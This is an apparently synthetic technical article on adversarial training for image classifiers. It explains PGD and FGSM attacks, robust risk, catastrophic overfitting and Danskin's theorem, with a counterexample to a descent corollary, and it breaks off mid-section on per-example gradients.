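# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent, and its weighted variants

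## Adversarial examples and the goal of robust classification

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning classifier to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. An attack algorithm alters each training input to raise the classifier's error, and the classifier then learns from the altered inputs instead of the originals. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) presents the version that most researchers treat as standard. Its attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly adjusts an input to increase the error, and every altered input counts equally in training. Weighted variants keep the attack and change only how much each input counts, often on the theory that inputs close to misclassification should count for more. Researchers disagree about whether this adds robustness, and much of the disagreement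 stems from how they measure it.

### How a classifier learns

An image classifier takes the pixel values x of a picture and computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is its prediction. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Cross-entropy loss, written L(θ, x, y), is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class y. The symbol θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a three-class network produces the logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax makes these into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the loss is 0.41 if the first class is the right one, 1.41 if the second is and 2.41 if the third is. Only the gaps between logits matter. That is easier to see in the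 equivalent form that Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{\,z_i - z_y}\Big)$$

The loss shrinks as the true class pulls ahead of the others, but it never quite reaches zero.

Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm draws a small random batch of labelled images, computes how the batch's average loss would change with each parameter, and moves θ a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. It then repeats these steps with another batch. One pass through the training set is an epoch, and a network may train for a hundred epochs or more.

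Most experiments on adversarial training use small images. MNIST is a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as frogs, ships and airplanes. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. The networks are mostly ResNets, which have shortcut connections that add each block's input to its output. These connections make very deep networks easier to train.

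### Adversarial examples and threat models

In their 2018 tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter show a photograph of a pig that a network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. They add a pattern that looks like static, multiplied by 0.005, and the network labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence, though a person still sees the same pig. The pattern is not random. The attack uses the gradient of the loss to change the image in a way that raises the loss, while keeping the network's parameters θ fixed. Training uses the same kind of gradient to lower the loss by changing θ instead of the image.

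An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model misclassifies it. A perturbed input is any input the attack returns, whether or not the model misclassifies it. Adversarial training uses perturbed inputs, many of which the model still classifies correctly.

The "stated limit" is part of a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could simply replace the picture. Most work on adversarial training assumes that the attacker will accept any wrong label and has complete knowledge of the network and its parameters (a "white-box" attacker). Real attackers often know less, but Carlini and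 colleagues cite an old rule of cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A network that withstands white-box attackers also withstands less informed ones, but the reverse is not always true.

The attacker may change every pixel value at once, but none by more than ε, the perturbation radius. The change δ must therefore satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the ℓ∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest single change. The images that satisfy this condition form the ℓ∞ ball around x, which is shaped like a box. Digital images ordinarily store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 8 of those levels. Some papers write this as ε = 8; others rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1 and write ε = 8/255, about 0.031. With this radius, a pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, but a value of 3 may go only from 0 to 11, because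 the result must still be a valid image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours).

This threat model is not a faithful picture of real attackers. Mądry and Kolter note that small rotations and shifts also fool image classifiers, and these can lie far outside the box. Carlini and colleagues concede that the threat model is "highly limited", but argue that a network that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. Their argument is a much better reason to distrust a network that fails the test than to trust one that passes.

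### Ordinary risk and robust risk

Ordinary training aims at a low ordinary risk, the expected loss on an image and label (x, y) drawn from the data distribution D:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

This formula does not account for an attacker. Adversarial examples are so rare among natural images that they barely affect the average, so a network can have a very low ordinary risk even when nearly every image has an adversarial example close to it. Mądry and Kolter call adversarial noise a "needle in a haystack".

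Robust risk puts the attacker inside the average, and adversarial training tries to minimise it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. L(θ, x+δ, y) is the loss on the image x after the attacker has added δ. The label y stays the same, on the assumption that so small a change does not alter what the image shows. The maximum over δ is the highest loss that any change within the radius can produce, and the search for it is the inner maximisation. The expectation averages these worst losses over images and labels. The minimum over θ is the training problem, or outer minimisation, which is to find the parameters that make this average lowest.

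Because the maximum is inside the expectation, the attacker chooses a separate δ for each image, knowing θ. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* that replacing the maximum with an average over random changes gives ordinary data augmentation. The expectation counts every image equally, whether the network classifies it by a wide margin or a narrow one, and weighted variants change this part of the formula.

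A network with a robust risk close to zero would withstand every attack within the radius, including attacks not yet invented. But computing the inner maximum exactly for a deep network takes an impractical amount of computation. An attack finds some δ where the loss is at most the true maximum. Adversarial training therefore reduces an underestimate of the robust risk, and how much this matters depends on how good the attack is.

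The same problem affects measurement. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack has altered them, so the figure means little unless the attack is named. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. At the same radius, its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. Researchers now mostly report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. In *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models, CIFAR-10 networks range from 82% to 94% in clean accuracy and from 27% to 64% under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255.

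### Worst-case changes, random noise and certificates

Small adversarial changes to an image can reduce a classifier's accuracy more than much larger random noise, so adversarial robustness is not the same as tolerance for noise. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the two kinds of change on MNIST in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

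A linear model explains much of why adversarial perturbations do more harm than random noise. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values and, for simplicity, that all the weights have the same size m. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by εmn. Moving each pixel by ε in a random direction typically shifts the score by only about εm√n, because most of the effects cancel. For a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072, the attacker's change is about 55 times as effective as random noise of the same size per pixel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

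Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether training on noise helps. Their ordinary MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of inputs perturbed by a one-step attack with a radius of 0.25. Training on images with random noise of the same size barely changed the error, which was 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on the attack's own outputs reduced it to 17.9%. Random testing is similarly weak. Carlini and colleagues estimate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion tries, while an attacker searches for the failure directly.

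Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call a classifier ε-robust at an input if every input within distance ε of it receives the same label. A certificate proves this for a particular input. It is a stronger guarantee than withstanding an attack, because it covers every change within the radius, while an attack tries only some of them. It shows that the label is stable, but not that it is correct. Adversarial training produces no certificates, and exact verification of common deep networks is NP-complete, so in the worst case the computation becomes infeasible as the network grows.

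A network can resist strong attacks on many images even when a verifier can prove it robust on almost none. Melis and colleagues adversarially trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, and it scored 41.99% under AutoAttack. They then ran a verification program on the first ten test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. It could not prove the network robust on any of them, and they put the certified accuracy at roughly zero. The true robust accuracy lies between the two figures, since an attack can miss adversarial examples and a verifier can run out of time. They also trained a second network of the same design to be easy to verify. Its certified accuracy was 35.84% and its AutoAttack accuracy 36.69%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point, but its clean accuracy was only 53.69%, compared with 73.55% for the first network. Results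 for adversarial training and its weighted variants are almost always uncertified and show only that particular attacks failed.

### From Wald to the 2017 formulation

The statistician Abraham Wald studied the min-max idea before neural networks existed, in papers of 1939 and 1945 on decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. In his setting, a statistician who does not know the true state of the world judges each rule by its expected loss in the worst state. Mądry and colleagues trace their formula to this work, but theirs takes the worst case separately for each image.

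Security researchers were studying attacks on simpler classifiers by 2004. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by optimising the input. Working independently, Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found one for every image they tried. In one demonstration, they altered a variety of correctly classified photographs so that the network labelled them all "ostrich". Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, even ones trained on entirely different data. The team also tried training on adversarial examples, which brought the test error of a small MNIST network below 1.2%, against 1.6% with a conventional penalty on large parameters. They wanted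 to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and their search was too slow for large-scale use.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a single-step attack that is fast enough to repeat for each batch, so the perturbed inputs can be updated as the network changes. The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. They trained on an equal mixture of the loss on clean images and the loss on perturbed ones.

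In 2015, Huang and colleagues and Shaham and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem, but they still used one-step attacks. Shaham's group reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scale, but their one-step attack was too weak to reveal the model's lack of robustness. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that this accuracy cannot reflect real robustness, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square.

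Mądry and colleagues made the min-max problem the explicit goal of training and studied how well an attack could solve its inner maximization. They found that when the perturbation radius is large, a network trained on one-step perturbations overfits to them and has no resistance to PGD, so they trained on perturbations generated by PGD instead.

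## The attack step: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent approximates the inner maximisation with a series of small changes to the image. Despite the name, the attack increases the loss, which is equivalent to gradient descent on the negative loss.

### The algorithm

PGD takes an image x with label y, a radius ε, a step size α and a number of steps K. It works as follows:

1. Add an independent random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
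2. Compute the loss at the current image, then use backpropagation to find how fast the loss changes with each pixel value. These rates are the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry in the gradient, +1 or −1.
4. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of its sign.
5. Clip any pixel value that is now more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range, and any value below 0 or above 255 back to 0 or 255.
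6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the attack has taken K steps, then return the last image.

In symbols, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

where Π stands for the projection in step 5. Projecting a point means moving it to the nearest allowed point. The allowed region here is a box, so clipping each pixel value separately is enough. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, combine both limits in one formula. If a pixel has the original value x and the attack proposes x′, the new value is

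$$\min\{255,\; x+\varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x-\varepsilon,\; x'\}\}$$

Kurakin and colleagues used this formula in their "basic iterative method", which is PGD without the random start. They moved each pixel one level at a time and took ten steps for a radius of 8, enough to reach the edge of the box. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point. They saw no benefit in attacking an image from several starting points within one batch, because the image gets a new starting point in every epoch. For CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of 2 levels at ε = 8, and for MNIST with 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3. In both cases the steps add up to more than the radius, so the attack has some room to change direction.

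### Why the attack uses the sign

Keeping only the sign may look wasteful, since it throws away how strongly each pixel affects the loss. Under an ℓ∞ limit, however, it gives the largest increase that a small step can produce. Let gᵢ be the gradient entry for pixel i. For a small change δ,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Each pixel contributes its own term to the sum, and the limit ε applies to each pixel separately. The loss therefore rises most when every pixel moves by ε, upwards if gᵢ is positive and downwards if it is negative. The total increase is ε times the sum of the absolute values |gᵢ|.

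Suppose the gradient is (2, −1) and no pixel may move by more than 0.1. The sign step (0.1, −0.1) raises the loss by 0.3. A step proportional to the gradient, (0.1, −0.05), raises the loss by only 0.25 because it moves the second pixel half as far as the limit allows. If the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the change instead, the step proportional to the gradient would be better.

The one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes the whole radius in a single stride:

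$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

FGSM is PGD with K = 1, α = ε and no random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that FGSM always finds the worst change if the gradient is the same everywhere in the box. When the gradient varies, a direction that raises the loss near x may lower it further out. PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step, so it can adjust its direction as the gradient changes.

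### A worked example

This example uses an image with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and a linear classifier with the score s = 2x₁ − x₂. The classifier predicts +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. For an input whose true label is +1, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), also called the logistic loss. The attack starts from the original input, (0.5, 0.2), with a radius of 0.3 and a step size of 0.1.

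The score is 0.8 and the gradient of the loss is about (−0.62, 0.31), so its sign is (−1, +1). Each step lowers x₁ by 0.1 and raises x₂ by 0.1, which reduces the score by 0.3.

| Steps taken | x₁ | x₂ | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.744 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.744 |

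The third step makes the score negative, so the classifier now gets the input wrong. The fourth step proposes (0.1, 0.6), but both values are then 0.4 away from where they started, which is more than allowed, so projection returns them to (0.2, 0.5), and further steps change nothing. Some weighted variants measure how hard an example is by the number of steps needed to make the classifier get it wrong, which is three here.

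FGSM reaches the same corner in one step of 0.3, because the sign of the gradient is the same everywhere for a linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the general rule that the attack can lower the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Here the maximum reduction is 0.3 × (2 + 1) = 0.9, which takes the score from 0.8 to −0.1.

With a random start, PGD would still end at the same corner, but the number of steps needed could change. The box runs from 0.2 to 0.8 for x₁ and from 0 to 0.5 for x₂, since a pixel value cannot be negative. From the opposite corner, (0.8, 0), PGD would need six steps.

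### How well PGD solves the inner problem

A deep network's loss can have many local maxima inside the box, points where any small change to the input lowers the loss. PGD stops at one of them, which may not be the highest.

Mądry and colleagues studied how much the starting point matters by running PGD repeatedly on the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For several images, they used 100,000 random starting points each and continued every run until the loss stopped rising. They tested both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

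The runs ended at many different maxima. These were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the directions to them from the original image were nearly at right angles to each other. The loss values for a given image were still tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. Halfway between two maxima, the loss was lower than at either end, so they were separate peaks, but it was much higher than at a random point. The loss usually levelled off after a small number of steps. Adversarial training made the peaks much lower without spreading them out.

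From this, Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD can stand in for all "first-order" attacks, which use only the loss and its gradient with respect to the input. Wherever PGD began, it ended at about the same loss. If gradients led to much higher peaks, some of the 100,000 runs should have found one. None did, so other first-order attacks probably would not either. They added that nearly all large-scale optimisation in machine learning relies on gradients, so first-order attacks include almost everything an attacker can do at present. A network that resists PGD should then resist all current attacks, including those by attackers who cannot see its gradients. They compared this with cryptography, where a system has to withstand attackers with limited computing time, not every conceivable attacker.

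"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" acknowledges that the step from PGD to other first-order attacks is a conjecture and that isolated higher peaks in the loss may exist. Its experiment compares only PGD runs from different starting points, all on the same loss. Even 100,000 starts are very few for a CIFAR-10 image, whose box of allowed perturbations has 2³⁰⁷² corners. Runs that reach similar loss values can also differ in success, because a small difference in loss can determine whether the network misclassifies an image near the decision boundary. On the paper's MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2% against 40-step PGD from one starting point and 90.4% when the attack could try 20.

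On very small networks, an exact solver can show how often PGD misses an adversarial example. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained such a network on MNIST with PGD, then used a solver to count the test images that had any adversarial example within a radius of 0.1. The network's accuracy was 97.66% against PGD, but its true robust accuracy was 96.7%, so PGD missed adversarial examples for about 1% of the images. The solver could not finish at a radius of 0.3 or on larger datasets.

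Newer attacks show a larger gap on CIFAR-10. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports networks with an accuracy of 54.63% against 50-step PGD but only 50.45% under AutoAttack. Nearly all the successful attacks came from AutoAttack's two refined versions of PGD, which are both first-order methods. The conjecture is therefore wrong if it means that no first-order attack causes many more misclassifications than plain PGD. It could still be roughly right about the height of the peaks in cross-entropy, since maximising that loss is not exactly the same as finding misclassifications.

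### The cost of the attack

Each PGD step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. The steps must run in sequence because each starts where the last one ended. Updating the parameters takes one more forward and backward pass, so training with PGD-K needs K + 1 pairs of passes per batch, compared with one for ordinary training. Training with the seven-step attack therefore takes eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

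Wong and colleagues timed PGD-7 against one-step training, which needs two pairs of passes, and against "free" adversarial training, which Ali Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019. The free method uses the same backward pass to update both the image and the parameters, and repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation can build up. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 13.1 seconds with the free method, 25.4 seconds with one-step training and 104.9 seconds with PGD-7, close to the 1:2:8 ratio expected from the number of passes.

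The number of attack steps only partly determines training time. The original CIFAR-10 training code of Mądry and colleagues took about 83 hours on the same hardware. Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy with PGD-7 in 17.5 minutes by using a smaller network, a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. Replacing PGD-7 with a one-step attack reduced the time to 6.3 minutes.

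### Training on a single step

One-step training saves computation, but in its plain form it can leave a network vulnerable to PGD, which led Mądry and colleagues to train with PGD instead. A wide network that they trained on FGSM perturbations with ε = 8 correctly classified 90.3% of clean test images, 95.1% of images perturbed by FGSM, and 0.0% of images perturbed by seven-step PGD.

Oddly, the network did better on attacked images than on clean ones. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had seen this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and called it "label leaking". FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient and changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the network can learn to recognise the change and read the label from it. The effect disappeared when the researchers used attacks that do not depend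 on the true label.

But label leaking cannot be the whole explanation. Kurakin and colleagues also trained a network on a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, without using the true label. At a radius of 8, the network's accuracy was 74.5% against that attack but 3.0% against a multi-step version. An ordinary network scored 1.8% against the multi-step version.

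Wong and colleagues found that small changes to FGSM could make one-step training work at 8/255. When the training attack started from the original image, the network had 0.00% accuracy against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. A random start and a step of 10/255 raised accuracy to 46.06%, but increasing the step to 16/255 brought it back to 0.00%. Wong and colleagues described their method as being as effective as PGD training. Its accuracy matched the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported, but was below the 50.69% that Wong and colleagues' own PGD-7 network reached when trained with the same faster techniques.

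They also saw robust accuracy rise for a while and then drop to zero, often within one epoch, and named this failure "catastrophic overfitting". Robust overfitting, a slower decline on test data that also affects PGD training, is a separate problem. They suggested that the random start helps by giving the network more varied perturbations, including ones inside the box as well as at its corners.

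Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation and rejected it. They trained with ten-step PGD but forced every perturbation to a corner of the box, and robust accuracy hardly changed, at 50.64% compared with 50.48% for normal PGD. They argued that the random start works by making the perturbation shorter. Some pixels start on the far side of the box and do not reach the edge, so the average length of the perturbation is about what FGSM would give with a step of 7/255. The curvature of the loss matters less over a shorter step. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start.

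To show how the collapse happens, they measured the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the surrounding box. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. Around epoch 23 of FGSM training at 8/255, the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The loss had become so curved around each image that a single long step no longer led to a high loss.

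One-step training can therefore work as long as the loss stays close to linear across the box, which is more likely at a small radius. On CIFAR-10, FGSM with a random start worked up to 9/255 and gave 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. Two-step PGD also collapsed, but only at larger radii. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented the collapse with GradAlign, a penalty on differences between the two gradients, but it made one-step training about three times slower.

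Researchers have since proposed many other remedies, which *SORA* (2026) groups into added randomness, penalties in the training loss and step sizes that adapt during training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast methods using the same network, schedule and data. One of the best on CIFAR-10 was NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images.

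| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 1,996 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.99% | 5,612 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 2,937 |
| PGD | 44.33% | 6,954 |
| PGD with parameter averaging | 50.49% | 7,027 |

Plain FGSM scores above zero because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, which may be from before the collapse. The one-step methods all used a running average of the network's parameters, so the fair comparison is with the last row. By that comparison, NuAT comes within half a point of PGD in less than half the time. It is much less dependable on other data, scoring 14.41% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, compared with 26.90% for PGD with averaging. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a simpler change, replacing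 the sign step with one designed for a different norm, raised FGSM's score from 37.28% to 46.77% with almost no extra computation, and none of the runs collapsed.

The most recent explanation concerns the network's parameters. Pan saved a network every 100 batches during plain FGSM training. Between two of these saves, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the parameters in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level the whole way, although most of the robustness disappeared, so the loss did almost nothing to push the parameters back. Images with the smallest logit margin, the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other one, tended to lose their robustness first.

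Pan's remedy is to reset the parameters to their running average whenever accuracy against PGD on held-out images drops by more than eight points. Combined with a stronger one-step method, this gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, and none of the four runs collapsed. Without the resets, half the runs collapsed. The remedy does not work for plain FGSM, because there the running average eventually drifts too. The four successful runs are also weak evidence of reliability, since Pan calculates that they are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

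## The training step: cross-entropy on perturbed inputs

After PGD perturbs a batch of images, Mądry and colleagues compute the cross-entropy on the perturbed images alone, then update the parameters as in ordinary training.

### The training loop

With m images in a batch and a learning rate η, the method is:

```
for each epoch:
    for each batch (x_1, y_1), ..., (x_m, y_m):
        for i = 1 to m:
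            δ_i ← PGD(θ, x_i, y_i)          # θ stays fixed
        hold δ_1, ..., δ_m constant
        loss ← (1/m) Σ_i L(θ, x_i + δ_i, y_i)
        g ← gradient of loss with respect to θ
        θ ← θ − η g
```

The factor 1/m gives every image the same coefficient in the loss, and a weighted variant changes only that factor.

The line that holds the perturbations constant needs some justification. PGD computes each δᵢ from the network's gradients, so a change in θ affects the loss both directly and by changing the perturbation that PGD would find. The loop ignores the second effect.

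### Danskin's theorem

A theorem that John Danskin published in 1966 explains when this is legitimate. For a single image, write g(θ, δ) for the loss L(θ, x+δ, y) and φ(θ) for the robust loss, the maximum of g over all allowed δ. The theorem assumes that the set of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded, as the box is, and that g has a gradient with respect to θ that varies continuously with both θ and δ. The rate at which φ changes as θ starts to move in a direction h is then

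$$\varphi'(\theta, h) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta^*(\theta)} \; h^\top \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta)$$

where Δ*(θ) is the set of all perturbations that reach the maximum. If only one perturbation δ* does so, the formula simplifies to

$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

The gradient of the robust loss is then the ordinary gradient at the worst perturbed input, with the perturbation held constant. Roughly, this works because δ* already maximizes the loss over the box. If δ* lies inside the box, the loss is flat around it, so a slight shift in δ* barely changes the loss. If δ* lies in a corner and the loss rises towards that corner, a slight change in θ leaves δ* there.

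The two-pixel classifier used to illustrate PGD also illustrates the theorem. It had θ = (2, −1), an input of (0.5, 0.2) with the label +1, and a radius of 0.3. The worst perturbed input was (0.2, 0.5), with a loss of 0.744. If we hold this input fixed, the gradient with respect to θ is about (−0.105, −0.262), and a step with a learning rate of 1 gives θ = (2.105, −0.738). PGD would still push the input to the same corner, but the loss there is now 0.667. A step on the clean input would have reduced the robust loss only to 0.712. Both steps raise the clean score, but they have opposite effects on how much an attacker can lower it. The step on the perturbed input reduces that amount from 0.9 to 0.85, while the step on the clean input increases it to 0.93.

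Deep networks do not fully meet the theorem's conditions. Most contain ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, so the loss has kinks where its gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land on a kink. A bigger difficulty is that PGD finds only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues respond by applying the theorem to a smaller set of perturbations, within which that local maximum is the highest point. This argument supports the claim that a training step lowers the loss on the perturbation PGD found, but not that it lowers the loss on the worst perturbation in the whole box. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes adversarial training as a heuristic to which Danskin's theorem "does not strictly apply".

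A bad enough attack can stop training. In an example from *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), the attacker tries to maximise max(x′, 0)² for x′ between −1 and 1, and the maximum is at x′ = 1. If the attack instead returns a point in the region x′ ≤ 0, where the loss is flat at zero, the gradient for the parameters is also zero and they never change.

### An error in the descent argument

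From the theorem, Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger corollary that if δ̄ is any maximiser and h = ∇θ g(θ, δ̄) is not zero, then −h is a descent direction for the robust loss. This is true if δ̄ is the only maximiser, but it can fail if several perturbations tie for the maximum.

The mistake in the proof is about the sign of the direction. The proof applies Danskin's formula to the direction +h. Since δ̄ is one of the maximisers, the maximum in the formula is at least h·h = ‖h‖², which is positive. So moving along +h raises the robust loss. The proof then concludes that moving along −h lowers it. For a differentiable function that would follow, because reversing the direction reverses the sign of the derivative. But φ′ is a one-sided derivative, which only measures what happens as θ sets off in the given direction, and at a kink the function can rise both ways. The derivative that the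 proof needed is

$$\varphi'(\theta, -h) = -\min_{\delta \in \Delta^*(\theta)} \; h^\top \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta)$$

It is negative only if the gradient of every tied perturbation has a positive inner product with h.

*Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) repeats the corollary and, in a single line, equates "−d is a descent direction" with a positive derivative along +d, a slip that is easy to miss. *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (2019) had already noted that the gradient formula requires a unique maximiser.

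Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproved the corollary with a counterexample. One of them, Volkan Cevher, teaches a very simple one in a lecture course. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, takes a single parameter θ and the function

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in [-1, 1]} \theta\delta = |\theta|$$

At θ = 0, every δ gives the value 0, so they all tie. Suppose the attack returns δ = 1. The gradient of θδ with respect to θ is then 1, and by the corollary a step in the direction −1 should lower φ. But a step of any size t > 0, however small, takes θ to −t and raises φ from 0 to t.

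In this example θ was already at the minimum, so no step could have helped. The same failure can occur when a better direction exists. Suppose two perturbations tie for the worst at θ = (0, 0), and their losses near that point are 1 + 2θ₁ + θ₂ and 1 − θ₁ + θ₂. A gradient step on the first loss with a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ to (−0.2, −0.1). The first loss falls from 1 to 0.5, but the second rises from 1 to 1.1, and so does the robust loss, which is the larger of the two. Lowering θ₂ alone by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts the remedy of Latorre's group to language models, likewise notes that making a model less sensitive to one adversarial example can make it more sensitive to others.

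That remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), finds several perturbations for each image and uses all their gradients to approximate the direction that lowers the robust loss fastest. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and training was more stable. But Latorre and colleagues report the faster start only for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using the mean and variance of the current batch. On networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, such as the usual ResNets, PGD training still did better. They write that current theory cannot explain this.

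Cevher concedes in his lecture that in practice the lack of descent "does not seem to matter". One possible reason is that exact ties are rare. If one perturbation gives even a slightly higher loss than all the others, a small enough step lowers the robust loss, at least in a smooth network. Near-ties are probably common, though. In a later talk, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher shows that attacks on the same image from different starting points end at clearly separate perturbations with similar losses, as Mądry and colleagues had also found. When there is a near-tie, a step of ordinary size can still raise the robust loss.

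The next update may well reverse the increase in robust loss. In the two-parameter example, PGD would now find the second perturbation, whose loss is 1.1. A step of the same size on that loss moves θ to (−0.1, −0.2), where the two losses are 0.6 and 0.9, so the robust loss is lower than it was at the start. Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss on perturbed training images fell steadily for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The counterexample shows that an individual step is not guaranteed to lower the robust loss, but it is not evidence that PGD training fails as a whole.

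### Which examples have the most influence

Equal coefficients do not give examples equal influence on the parameters. To see why, write the cross-entropy in terms of the logits:

$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating the second term with respect to zᵢ gives e^{zᵢ} divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the softmax probability pᵢ. The first term contributes −1 for the true class and nothing for the others. Together,

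$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - e_y$$

where e_y is a vector with a 1 in the position of the true class and zeros elsewhere.

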